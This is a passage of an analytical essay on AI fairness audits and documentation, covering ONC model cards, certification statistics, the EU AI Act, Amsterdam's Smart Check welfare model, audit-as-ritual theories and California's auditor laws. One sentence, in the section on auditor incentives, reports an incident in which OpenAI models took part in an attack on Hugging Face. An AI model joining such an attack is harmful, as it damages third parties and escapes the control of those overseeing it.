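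Another objection concerns the anti-discrimination rule that ONC now relies on. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act and its regulations require healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use variables measuring race, sex, age, disability and similar characteristics. California reasonably argues that this becomes much harder without model cards, since a hospital can't check a tool's inputs if the vendor won't disclose them.

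Even a hospital that knows all of a tool's inputs could overlook a serious problem. The software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied didn't use race, so a hospital looking for tools with race as a variable would miss it. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but someone would first have to suspect that something was wrong. If a model card stated both what the software predicted (next year's costs) and its intended use (finding patients who need more care), a reader might notice the mismatch.

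The letter gives another example where that comparison would help. The University of California, San Francisco reported bias in a model that predicted which patients would miss their appointments. The clinic double-booked those patients' slots, and it double-booked poor and marginalised patients more often than others. Even if the predictions were quite accurate, people who already had trouble reaching a clinic could get a worse appointment when they arrived.

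### The fields for sexual orientation and gender identity

According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, the HTI-5 proposal would also have removed the sexual orientation and gender identity fields that HTI-1 had added to the certification requirements for patient records. Without those fields, a hospital that wanted to know whether a sepsis alert worked as well for transgender patients as for other patients would have to collect the information separately.

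ONC seems not to have finalised this change in HTI-5. The proposal, as published in the Federal Register (2025), lists "Patient Demographics" first among its clinical criteria. The contents list of the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), omits that entry but keeps the other three clinical criteria. This is indirect evidence, and it doesn't rule out a change through some other rule or policy.

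Keeping the fields would make a test possible but not certain, because some patients won't answer and a single hospital may have very few transgender patients with sepsis. If certified software dropped the fields, even many hospitals working together would have difficulty running one.

### What low use can show

If clinicians rarely opened the cards, that is a good reason to stop designing them for clinicians at work. A doctor who receives a sepsis alert has to make a decision about the patient and won't stop to read about training data. But clinicians' low use of the cards is a much weaker reason to conclude that the information was useless. Nonalgorithmic argues that the real readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software, and some public comments made the same point.

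Suppose a hospital has 3,000 clinicians and a committee of ten that approves new tools. All ten members read the model card for a tool that predicts kidney failure, see that its developer tested it on very few patients under 30, and restrict it to older adults. No clinician opens the card. Usage records would show that only 0.3% of potential readers had looked at it, even though it had changed the treatment of every younger patient. A model card may need only one careful reader per hospital, if that reader has the authority to act.

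At the proposal stage, ONC wrote that there was no public evidence of "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" accessing an attribute. This is also weaker than a finding that nobody used the cards, because hospitals have little reason to publish such evidence and a committee that turns down a product seldom announces it. The rule had been in force for only a year, a short time compared with how long hospitals take to buy and replace software.

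Still, the cards' defenders have the same problem. California did not identify a hospital that rejected, restricted or repaired a tool because of a source attribute. If the cards had regularly prevented harm, someone who opposed their removal would probably have given examples. The evidence therefore counts against displaying a list of 31 items in clinical software, at least as something for clinicians to use. A shorter document written for the people who choose the software might do better.

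The agency that runs Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, is an example of a reader with the authority to act. In a six-state pilot, AI helps decide in advance whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments. Nonalgorithmic reports, from records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that the agency sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors during the first three months. Its complaints included late decisions and denials that appeared to be wrong. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved about 58% of them, which raised the overall approval rate to 84%.

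These records showed what the software did to particular requests, which a vendor's advance description can't show. They also went to an agency that could demand changes. The public learned of them only through a lawsuit. An overall reversal rate doesn't show whether reviewers missed a larger share of the wrongful denials for patients with rare diseases, but the agency could check the individual decisions.

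Hospitals can still write the 31 attributes into their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for them again with each update. Large hospitals can presumably insist on this more easily than small rural ones. Researchers could then compare what the two groups buy and which tools they restrict, although the hospitals would differ in many other ways. In a fairer test, researchers would give model cards to a random half of the committees considering the same product and record what each committee asks, tests and decides.

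## What a certificate of good process establishes

A hospital or employer that can't test an AI system itself may rely on a certificate showing that the developer followed a sound procedure. To conclude from this that the system is acceptable, the buyer has to assume three things:

1. The procedure would find any serious harm.
2. The developer repairs what the procedure finds.
3. The system goes on working as it did in the tests, for similar people and in similar conditions.

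If any of these is false, a system can have an honest certificate and still do serious harm.

The first assumption is especially doubtful for small groups. Suppose one in five hiring tools selects 35% of a certain group and 50% of everyone else, and the other tools are fair. A certifier turns away any tool whose test reveals the gap. With only 20 members of the group, the test will detect it about 26% of the time. If every fair tool passes, the share of certified tools that are biased is

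(0.2 × 0.74) / (0.2 × 0.74 + 0.8) ≈ 0.16

so the certificate lowers the chance of buying a biased tool only from 20% to 16%. With 85 members, the test would detect the gap 80% of the time, and the chance would fall to about 5%. The wording on the two certificates could be identical.

The second assumption fails wherever no one is required to act on the results, as under New York's hiring law. The third assumption was the weak point in the audit of pymetrics, whose software checked its models on a reference group that may not have resembled real applicants.

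Losses at each step also compound. If a procedure finds 80% of serious harms, the developer repairs 80% of those, and 80% of the repairs last, the whole process prevents only about half of the serious harms in the long run (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

### What an auditor's opinion covers

Accountants use a narrower idea of certification, which they call assurance. An independent professional examines the evidence for a stated claim and gives an opinion on it. In a financial audit, the claim is that the company's accounts contain no errors large enough to matter. A company close to bankruptcy can get a favourable opinion if its accounts show its financial position correctly.

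*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adapts this practice to AI. It was written by staff of BABL AI, which sells such audits. The paper proposes a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor decides whether a system meets published criteria derived from a law or standard. The auditor learns how the system works, reviews the organisation's documents, and verifies them, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation. The auditor then publishes an opinion on each criterion and an overall result.

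An auditor can test the system directly or check tests the organisation has already done. BABL AI took the second approach for New York's hiring law and wrote 14 criteria, some of which go well beyond the law. For example, the organisation must have someone accountable for bias who can influence changes to the product, and it must have assessed the tool's risks. These checks could reveal problems that the required ratios miss. If the software lists candidates over several pages, those on the first page may be much more likely to get an interview, and the auditor can ask whether the calculations account for this.

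Whether an organisation has identified the "relevant" risks is still a matter of judgement. If neither the organisation nor the auditor thinks of applicants who use screen readers, the tool could meet all 14 criteria and be unusable for them.

BABL AI's staff acknowledge that their audits depend on the underlying rule, and that overly restrictive requirements can reduce an audit to "a checklisting exercise". They also warn of opinion shopping, in which clients look for a lenient auditor and auditors make their audits easy to pass. These warnings deserve some weight because they come from people with a business interest in more auditing.

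Financial auditors can issue a "disclaimer of opinion", which explains why they can't reach a conclusion. AI auditing has no widely adopted equivalent, though one would be particularly useful for small groups. An auditor who passed a tool for women and men but disclaimed any opinion on deaf applicants would tell buyers more than one who simply passed it. The vendor might find the certificate with the disclaimer harder to advertise.

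### The steps in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns this kind of reasoning into a legal procedure. It treats systems used in hiring, credit, education and welfare, among other areas, as high-risk, and requires their providers, usually the organisations that developed them, to complete several steps.

| Step | What the provider has to do | What this establishes about a small group |
|---|---|---|
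| Data governance (Article 10) | Use sufficiently representative data, look for possible biases and take measures against them | The provider looked for bias, at least in the groups it thought of |
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Describe the system, its tests and its limitations, including its accuracy for specific groups it is meant to serve | An accuracy figure, if the provider tested that group |
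| Quality management (Article 17) | Keep written procedures for design, testing, data and risk management | Nothing about how the system treats that group |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Show that the system meets the requirements before selling it or putting it into use | Someone has checked the earlier steps against the law |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | Possibly a failure that the tests missed, if the data identify the group |

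In hiring, credit, education and welfare, providers assess their own systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, notes that biometric systems are the only ones on the Act's list of high-risk uses that can currently require assessment by an outside body. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, follows the procedure for that product. An employer who buys a hiring tool will therefore usually receive the vendor's own declaration.

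The amendments also affect what providers can learn about small groups. A new Article 4a lets them use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, health or sexual orientation, to find and correct bias if no other data would work. This could help reveal bias involving characteristics that organisations normally avoid recording. However, the provider can't give anyone else access to the data, and must delete it after correcting the bias, if not earlier. An outside auditor may therefore be unable to repeat the provider's calculation, and the provider may have no data left to check whether the bias has come back.

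The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026. Because the standards and national authorities weren't ready, the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Vendors of hiring tools therefore don't have to complete these steps yet.

A hiring tool already on the market when the requirements begin to apply needs no assessment unless its design changes significantly, in which case it must go through the full procedure. A vendor that learns its older tool rejects too many people with a certain disability therefore has an incentive to leave the design alone to avoid the assessment, although discrimination law would still apply.

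### What the standards add

Phrases such as "sufficiently representative" are imprecise, and harmonised standards are meant to fill in the detail. If a provider follows a standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system conforms with the law. But the European Commission explains in its request for the AI standards that this presumption extends only to the requirements the standard covers.

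The first of these standards, EN 18286, covers quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October through a Commission decision in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard applies to the management system of an organisation that provides AI. Following it does not create a presumption that a vendor's data include enough wheelchair users or that its error rates are similar across groups.

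People can easily read more into a certificate of good process than it establishes. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC, which contributed to the standard, moves directly from "practical processes which can be verified" to "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". Better-run companies may well make safer products on average, but an applicant from a small group needs to know whether one particular product is safe.

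The standard on bias, prEN 18283, matters more to that applicant, and it is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, lists a draft dated November 2026 in *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026). A companion draft covers dataset quality, including how representative datasets are, according to StandICT.eu's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. European standards bodies had approved two earlier documents on data quality and bias, but *Standardised bias?* describes these as technical recommendations or specifications, not standards.

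According to Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, the bias draft would require providers to identify the groups at risk, starting from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter's list includes disability, age, language and sexual orientation as well as sex and ethnic origin, which makes it a much broader starting point than New York's. For each risk, providers would choose and justify a measure, set a tolerance before testing, and record the results in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation. The burden of proof would be on the provider to show that its system is acceptable.

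That last rule, like the equivalence tests that drug regulators use, removes the advantage of having little data. But even a fair tool will rarely pass for a very small group. The provider could recruit more people from the group or admit that it can't tell whether the tool is fair to them. The easiest option would be to decide that the group isn't at risk and leave it out.

The draft requires tests of the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing what happens to people in practice. Napolitano also points out that the bias profile stays between the provider and the authorities, so applicants have no right to see which measure the provider chose or how much bias it considers acceptable. According to DIN's summary, the standard covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", but an applicant may object to a bias that neither of them minds.

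Outsiders can comment on drafts, but their comments may come too late for the first edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that if the response to a public consultation is positive, the standards bodies may skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version. If they do this with the bias standard, a disability organisation could point out a missing test and still see the standard published without it. Concerns about the drafting led to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in late November.

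### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had already tried to build a high-risk system responsibly. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. In more than half of investigations, they find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

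The city gave journalists the model's code and ran tests for them on its confidential data. The main accounts are Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and Lighthouse Reports' technical analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

The developers took nearly every step that guides to responsible AI recommend. They chose a type of model whose predictions people can interpret and gave it 15 inputs. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. They carried out a human rights assessment and tested for bias. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also listed the model in a public register.

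The city also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent them. The council's comments persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age. But in March 2022, the council asked the city to end the experiment. It considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

To test for bias, the city had to decide what to measure. Lighthouse Reports compares four possible measures, using the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

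| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Which group does worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of applicants not needing investigation who were flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. But even perfect equality on that measure can leave a gap on the third, because

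share of the innocent flagged = share of everyone wrongly flagged / (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of the group whose applications do need investigation. The figures in the table imply a *p* of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of each group, it would flag about 26% of the innocent Dutch applicants and 35% of the innocent non-Dutch ones. The city could have truthfully reported that it had met its fairness target, and an innocent applicant's chance of being investigated would still have depended on nationality.

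### Bias corrected, then reversed

In May 2022, the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing an algorithm, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

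The model had learned from 3,400 past investigations. To correct it, the city's analysts gave more weight to past cases in which Western applicants had needed investigation or non-Western applicants hadn't, and less weight to the rest. This almost eliminated the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

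Full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and the correction widened the gap without the city noticing. The city later confirmed that its bias analysis hadn't looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that balancing results by migration background wouldn't guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes. The results the city gave Lighthouse Reports covered sex, age, nationality and parenthood one at a time, so they can't show whether he was right.

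A live pilot ran from June to August 2023, with real consequences for the people flagged. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, flagged more people than the city had intended, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

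Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the cut-off too low, at a risk score of 0.56. More than half of the past cases used for training had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations, but the low cut-off doesn't explain why the bias changed direction.

Part of the reversal could be chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. Even a model that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap that large about 16% of the time. But the city had set out to show that the model was fair, and its project manager admitted that it could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. The city ended the project in November 2023, having spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte's contract.

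### Did the process fail or work?

Critics can point out that the assessments, approvals and bias correction all came before a pilot in which the model was biased. If the city had stopped testing after the correction, it would have had a faulty model with thorough documents and favourable results on its chosen measure. Those documents might well have satisfied the current draft of the EU's bias standard, which recommends but does not require testing real-world outcomes.

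Defenders can reply that the pilot was part of the process. The city tested the model on a limited number of people, found that it didn't work and abandoned it, as a careful organisation should. It could easily have explained away the results or asked for another year, as the project team wanted.

The defenders are right about the process as a whole, but their point gives little support to certificates issued before launch. The evidence that stopped Smart Check came from the live pilot, and the people wrongly flagged in it bore part of the burden. Even with that evidence, the project ended only because an elected official was willing to end it. Twenty months earlier, without a bias test, the Participation Council had asked for the project to end because it thought the risk to applicants' rights was out of proportion to the amount of fraud.

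Ending the pilot didn't make the welfare system fair either, because applications went back to caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". The caseworkers never had to pass the test that the model failed. That is a good reason to test human decisions too, but it does little to justify introducing a model that also failed to reduce investigations.

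### How documents go out of date

Before the pilot, the Dutch Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process "on almost all sensitive characteristics". The city had test results to support this, but a few months later the live results suggested the opposite. Anyone relying on the entry would have been misled, even though it had been written honestly.

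A document becomes outdated most obviously when the model is retrained. Reweighting Smart Check's data, for example, changed the results for parents as well as for the nationalities the reweighting was meant to help. An error rate measured on one version of a model is only indirect evidence about the next version.

A document can also become misleading when the users change, even if the model stays the same. The hypothetical speech recognition model got 31% of words wrong for people with dysarthria and 6% for others. At a clinic where one caller in 100 has dysarthria, the average error rate is about 6%. At a stroke clinic where half the callers have it, the average is 18.5%. A buyer for the stroke clinic who saw only the first average would badly underestimate the error rate there. Even the 31% figure could be too low for the stroke clinic if its patients have more severe symptoms than the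 people in the test.

Changing a cut-off can have just as large an effect, because groups that fare equally at one cut-off may fare very differently at another, as with New York's scoring rates. If Amsterdam had raised Smart Check's cut-off above 0.56 to reduce its investigators' workload, fewer innocent people would have been investigated, but bias tests at 0.56 couldn't have shown how many of them would come from each group.

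The AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation up to date and to repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. But a customer who adjusts a threshold within the range the provider allows, or receives applications from a different mix of people, probably won't trigger a new assessment. Providers could reduce this problem by stating the version, threshold and population behind each result, and which changes would require a new test.

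Otherwise, the Act relies on monitoring after sale to catch such changes. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan and instead require it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. This lets providers adapt their plans to their own products, but it may also let them monitor little more than overall accuracy, which can hide a complete failure for a small group.

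## The argument that auditing is a ritual, and the replies

Better statistics and tighter rules could close many of the gaps in AI audits, but some sociologists would expect the gaps to persist because they think organisations adopt audits largely to look trustworthy. On this view, an audit that overlooks a small group may still serve that purpose.

### Comfort, ceremony and symbolic compliance

In the late twentieth century, auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and government departments. Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, attributes this to political demands for accountability and argues that people expect more of audits than auditors can deliver. An auditor can't watch thousands of nurses, so auditors tend to check the organisation's own controls, such as whether a procedure exists and somebody signed the form. Power, an accounting scholar, says these checks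 give outsiders comfort, the feeling that someone has looked. Organisations then reshape their work to make it easy to audit, and may neglect whatever leaves no record.

If Power is right, AI developers will improve what auditors measure and little else. Evidence that audited companies also improved on tasks and groups outside the audit would count against the theory. The theory has critics, including Maltby (2007) in *There is no such thing as audit society*. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) responds to criticism about how the effects persist. Power argues that the audit trail sustains them, because people who routinely leave records for auditors get into the habit of producing more.

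An older theory explains how an organisation can have impressive procedures that hardly affect its work. Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) distinguishes an organisation's formal structure (its departments, policies and official procedures) from the work its staff do. Organisations adopt many parts of this structure because the law, the professions or public opinion treats them as signs of responsibility, whether or not they help. But official rules are general and the work varies from case to case, so a standard medical treatment, for instance, may make little sense for a particular patient.

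Managers let the work depart from the rules because enforcing every rule would damage the work and openly abandoning the rules would lose outside support. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. Managers also avoid inspections that would expose the gap, and accrediting agencies and other outsiders often cooperate by accepting credentials at face value. None of this requires anyone to lie, and Meyer and Rowan think that staff who believe in the procedures may work harder to make things turn out well. They take no position on whether such organisations do worse overall.

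Applied to AI, their theory suggests that companies will welcome reviews of their procedures but resist tests of how their systems treat people. It also suggests that buyers will learn little about that treatment from good paperwork. The first prediction would be wrong if companies readily allowed such tests, and the second would be wrong if companies with the most thorough procedures consistently made fewer errors about small groups.

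The sociologist Lauren Edelman extended this line of thought to the courts. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, US employers set up equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found that people came to treat these structures as signs of compliance, and that judges increasingly did too.

In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) examined how this affects people who sue, using 989 federal opinions in job discrimination cases up to 1999. They counted a judge as deferring to a structure if the opinion treated it as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, without properly considering whether it worked. In one case, the employer's policy told employees to report harassment first to their immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The court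 recognised the defect but ruled for the employer because "any reasonable policy will do".

In their statistical model, each structure a judge deferred to multiplied the employee's odds of at least a partial victory by

e^(−1.10) ≈ 0.33

An employee with an otherwise even chance of winning would have about a 25% chance if the judge deferred to the employer's structure without examining it, and a 23% chance if the judge examined it and found it adequate. An employer therefore gained almost as much from an unexamined policy as from a good one. Judges deferred to nearly twice as many structures as they examined and approved. In district courts, the share of opinions with some deference rose from 20–30% in the 1970s and 1980s to over 35% by 1999.

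The link held even among opinions by the same judge, so differences between judges don't explain it. But judges may defer more readily when the employee's case is weak for other reasons, and if so, the model's estimate of the effect is too high.

Edelman's theory predicts that courts and regulators will count an AI audit in a company's favour without asking whether the audit could have found the harm in question. The theory would be proved wrong if judges routinely asked which groups the auditor tested and how many people were in each.

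Some structures are more than symbolic. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book on the theory, raises the question of when symbolic structures might be effective. Krieger and colleagues cite research that suggests part of an answer. In that research, employers had to answer to the government for their goals and timetables for hiring and promoting women and minorities. Those goals and timetables put more women and minorities into management, while diversity training had little effect.

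### How critics apply the theory to AI

In *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap*, Sloane warns that "algorithmic audit" has no clear definition, so audits can become "toothless reputation polishers" or lend respectability to products based on pseudoscience. As an example of the second danger, software could be sold as a way to judge honesty from a face but actually advance half of all applicants at random. Its impact ratios would be close to 1 for every large group, so it would pass a bias audit even though it could not judge honesty.

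Audit washing means using an audit to make a system look acceptable without examining or changing what harms people. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), by Goodman and Tréhu, describes a privacy assessment that Google submitted to the Federal Trade Commission, which often requires such assessments when it settles privacy cases. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, but during the period it covered, courts ruled against Google in cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law. Such an assessment compares a company's practices with the company's own goals, so it can be accurate and still miss a violation of the law.

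Goodman and Tréhu's main case is harder to classify. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, under pressure from Congress and campaigners, and two years later the auditors published a sharply critical 89-page report. The weakness was that nothing obliged Facebook to act on the findings. The company's chief operating officer said it would not make every change the auditors wanted, and the head of the campaign group Color of Change called recommendations without action "a road map without a vehicle". Still, the report embarrassed the client, so it did not provide comfort in Power's sense, and one of the auditors later credited it with "groundbreaking tangible outcomes".

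The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, argued in 2023 that audits risk entrenching the power of large technology companies, because these companies can absorb the cost of required audits and help define what an audit is by building and licensing auditing tools. Policymakers may also neglect stronger measures, such as banning certain uses. The institute notes that Microsoft and Twitter both publicised ethics or auditing initiatives and later disbanded ethics teams. It still praises audits by journalists and independent researchers, including *Gender Shades*, and inspections in which a regulator checks a company against a clear standard of harm.

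Industry support for audits seems to contradict Meyer and Rowan, who expected organisations to avoid inspection. A defender of their theory could reply that companies support only ceremonial inspections. But if both enthusiasm for audits and reluctance to accept them count as evidence of ritual, no behaviour could refute the theory. It is testable only if it predicts which audits companies will accept, so it needs to distinguish audits of procedures from audits of outcomes.

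ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* (2026) argues most bluntly that audits "deliver legitimacy without justice". It describes an auditor, paid by the client, who picks convenient metrics, treats failures for intersectional groups as edge cases, and produces a report that discourages further questions. The post's case histories add little support. Its account of Amazon's recruiting tool conflicts with Reuters' original reporting. It also claims that the only change to the health-cost software was removing race from the inputs, but race had never been an input, and a better prediction target greatly reduced the bias.

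### What auditors have to gain and lose

Usually, the company under audit pays the auditor. An auditor who reports serious faults may lose the next contract, but even scrupulous auditors can't prevent a company from exploiting their mistakes. Suppose each auditor has a 30% chance of missing a certain fault, independently of the others, and a company hires three and publishes only the most favourable report. The chance that at least one of them misses the fault is

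1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

so the company has about a two in three chance of getting a clean report, although nobody has been dishonest.

The company often influences the choice of metric as well. The pymetrics auditors, for example, agreed not to question the four-fifths rule. If a law doesn't specify a method, auditors may choose their own. AI Now reports that Deloitte proposed applying its own methods under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large online platforms to undergo audits. A firm that sells the same method to many clients has a commercial reason to prefer tests that work on every product, and a test with deaf applicants or wheelchair users may not be suitable for all of them.

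Companies also control access to their systems. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the evaluator METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to investigate an incident in which OpenAI models took part in an attack on Hugging Face. This doesn't show that METR softened its findings, and METR may have had no practical alternative. But few independent researchers could pay that much themselves, so a company that dislikes an evaluator's questions can make the next investigation much harder by withholding credits.

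After a bad audit result, the company normally decides what to publish and whether to fix the fault, stop using the tool, or carry on as before. A small group has little influence on that decision because losing its members as customers costs the company little. So even an otherwise independent auditor might make no difference to that group.

### California's two laws on AI auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws that address some of these incentives. Their main requirements take effect later.

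AB 1405 requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering, according to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit, or audit a company if they have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these requirements if they meet certain conditions.

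Earlier versions of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. The digest of the final law mentions neither ban. An auditor could therefore apply for a job with a client soon after delivering the report, unless the general rule on conflicts of interest prevents it.

SB 813 covers a more select group, "independent verification organizations", which must show expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating them. The agency must consider whether an organisation is free from the control of the company it assesses. The company may pay a reasonable market rate, but the payment can't depend on the results. This rules out a bonus for a clean report,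 though the organisation may still hope the company will hire it again.

No developer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit to operate in California. An analysis by the California Assembly describes an earlier version in which a new commission would have published minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems, but the final law has no such commission. The agency's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency consults civil society groups "as appropriate", so disabled people, for example, have no guaranteed place.

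SB 813 defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. This is very close to the kind of auditing Power described. An auditor could satisfy the definition by confirming that a company has a procedure for testing for bias, without testing how the product treats people. The auditor is free to test the product itself, and state discrimination law may give some companies a reason to ask for that.

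SB 813 will also test Edelman's prediction. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the recognised standards will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Judges could use this rule to ask whether the auditor had tested the system on people like the plaintiff, or they could treat the audit as they treated the defective harassment policy.

### What audits have achieved elsewhere

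Defenders of auditing can point to older fields where auditors found serious faults. In 2002, internal auditors at the telephone company WorldCom discovered that it had disguised $3.8 billion of ordinary costs as investments. In 2021, the US Federal Aviation Administration assessed Mexico's aviation authority and found that it did not meet international safety standards. Mexican airlines could not add services to the United States until Mexico corrected this in 2023.

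These examples show that auditing is not always a ritual, though they don't show how often auditors succeed. WorldCom also complicates the argument about payment. Its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts, and employees on the company's own payroll found the fraud. They had access to the ledgers and were willing to pursue what they found. In both cases the auditors could compare the evidence with a fairly clear standard, which AI auditors often lack.

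An audit also leaves a record that other people can use. The German Marshall Fund quotes Stanford University's AI Audit Challenge, a competition for auditing tools, as saying that audits allow journalists and public officials to check companies' statements. Amsterdam's documents and test results let journalists investigate Smart Check, and New York's published ratios let researchers calculate how much the missing data might matter. Even a poor audit can be useful. A scholar compared Google's favourable privacy assessment with the court rulings, and it became evidence against such assessments.

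An audit record can help a company defend itself, as Edelman's research shows. How much it helps an injured person depends on how detailed it is and who can see it. A table of selection rates, sample sizes and untested groups could help an applicant's lawyer far more than a signed statement that the auditor followed the law.

Perhaps the most practical reply is that abolishing weak audits might leave nothing in their place. Critics usually answer that they want bans, regulators' inspections or more power for affected people. Much depends on whether audits displace those measures or help bring them about. AI Now shows that companies prefer voluntary frameworks to binding rules, but that doesn't mean legislators would have passed stronger rules without audits. Regulators' inspections would also run into some of the same problems. An inspector with data on 20 applicants from a small ethnic group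 can't measure a hiring tool's bias any more precisely than a private auditor can.

### The companies named in Gender Shades

The best evidence that an audit can change AI products comes from Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Microsoft, IBM and Face++, the three companies named in *Gender Shades*, all released new versions of their products within seven months of that audit. Raji and Buolamwini tested the new versions on the same photographs in August 2018, along with products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

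| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

Every company named in the first audit at least halved its error rate for the group its software had served worst. Amazon and Kairos, which were not named in that audit, had error rates in 2018 similar to those the named companies had started with. This suggests that publicity made a difference, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too. The named companies might also have improved somewhat without the audit, because face-analysis software was advancing quickly.

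*Saving Face* (2020), a follow-up by Raji, Gebru and colleagues, found that companies' improvements were largely limited to what earlier audits had tested. For instance, a company can correct its gender labels without making its software equally good at estimating age. The paper also described risks of the audits themselves. Collecting more photographs of an under-represented group makes a test more accurate but can invade the privacy of the people photographed. Publishing a test so that outsiders can check the results also helps companies tune their products to it.

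Power would predict narrow improvement, but so would an engineer, because new training data for one task may do nothing for another. A company could sincerely want to fix its software and still fix only the fault someone had measured. These results therefore support Power's prediction, but they don't establish that the company was acting for appearance's sake.

### Ritual or weak measurement

The evidence supports some of these predictions much better than others.

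| Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Developers improve what auditors measure and little else | Supported for face analysis, but an ordinary engineering explanation fits equally well |
| Companies accept reviews of procedure and resist tests of outcomes | Mixed: most New York employers published no results, but pymetrics gave researchers four million application records without a veto over their findings |
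| Good procedures say little about outcomes for small groups | Largely untested, because hardly anyone has compared the two across companies |
| Courts and regulators credit an audit without examining it | Supported for older workplace policies; no comparable study covers AI audits |

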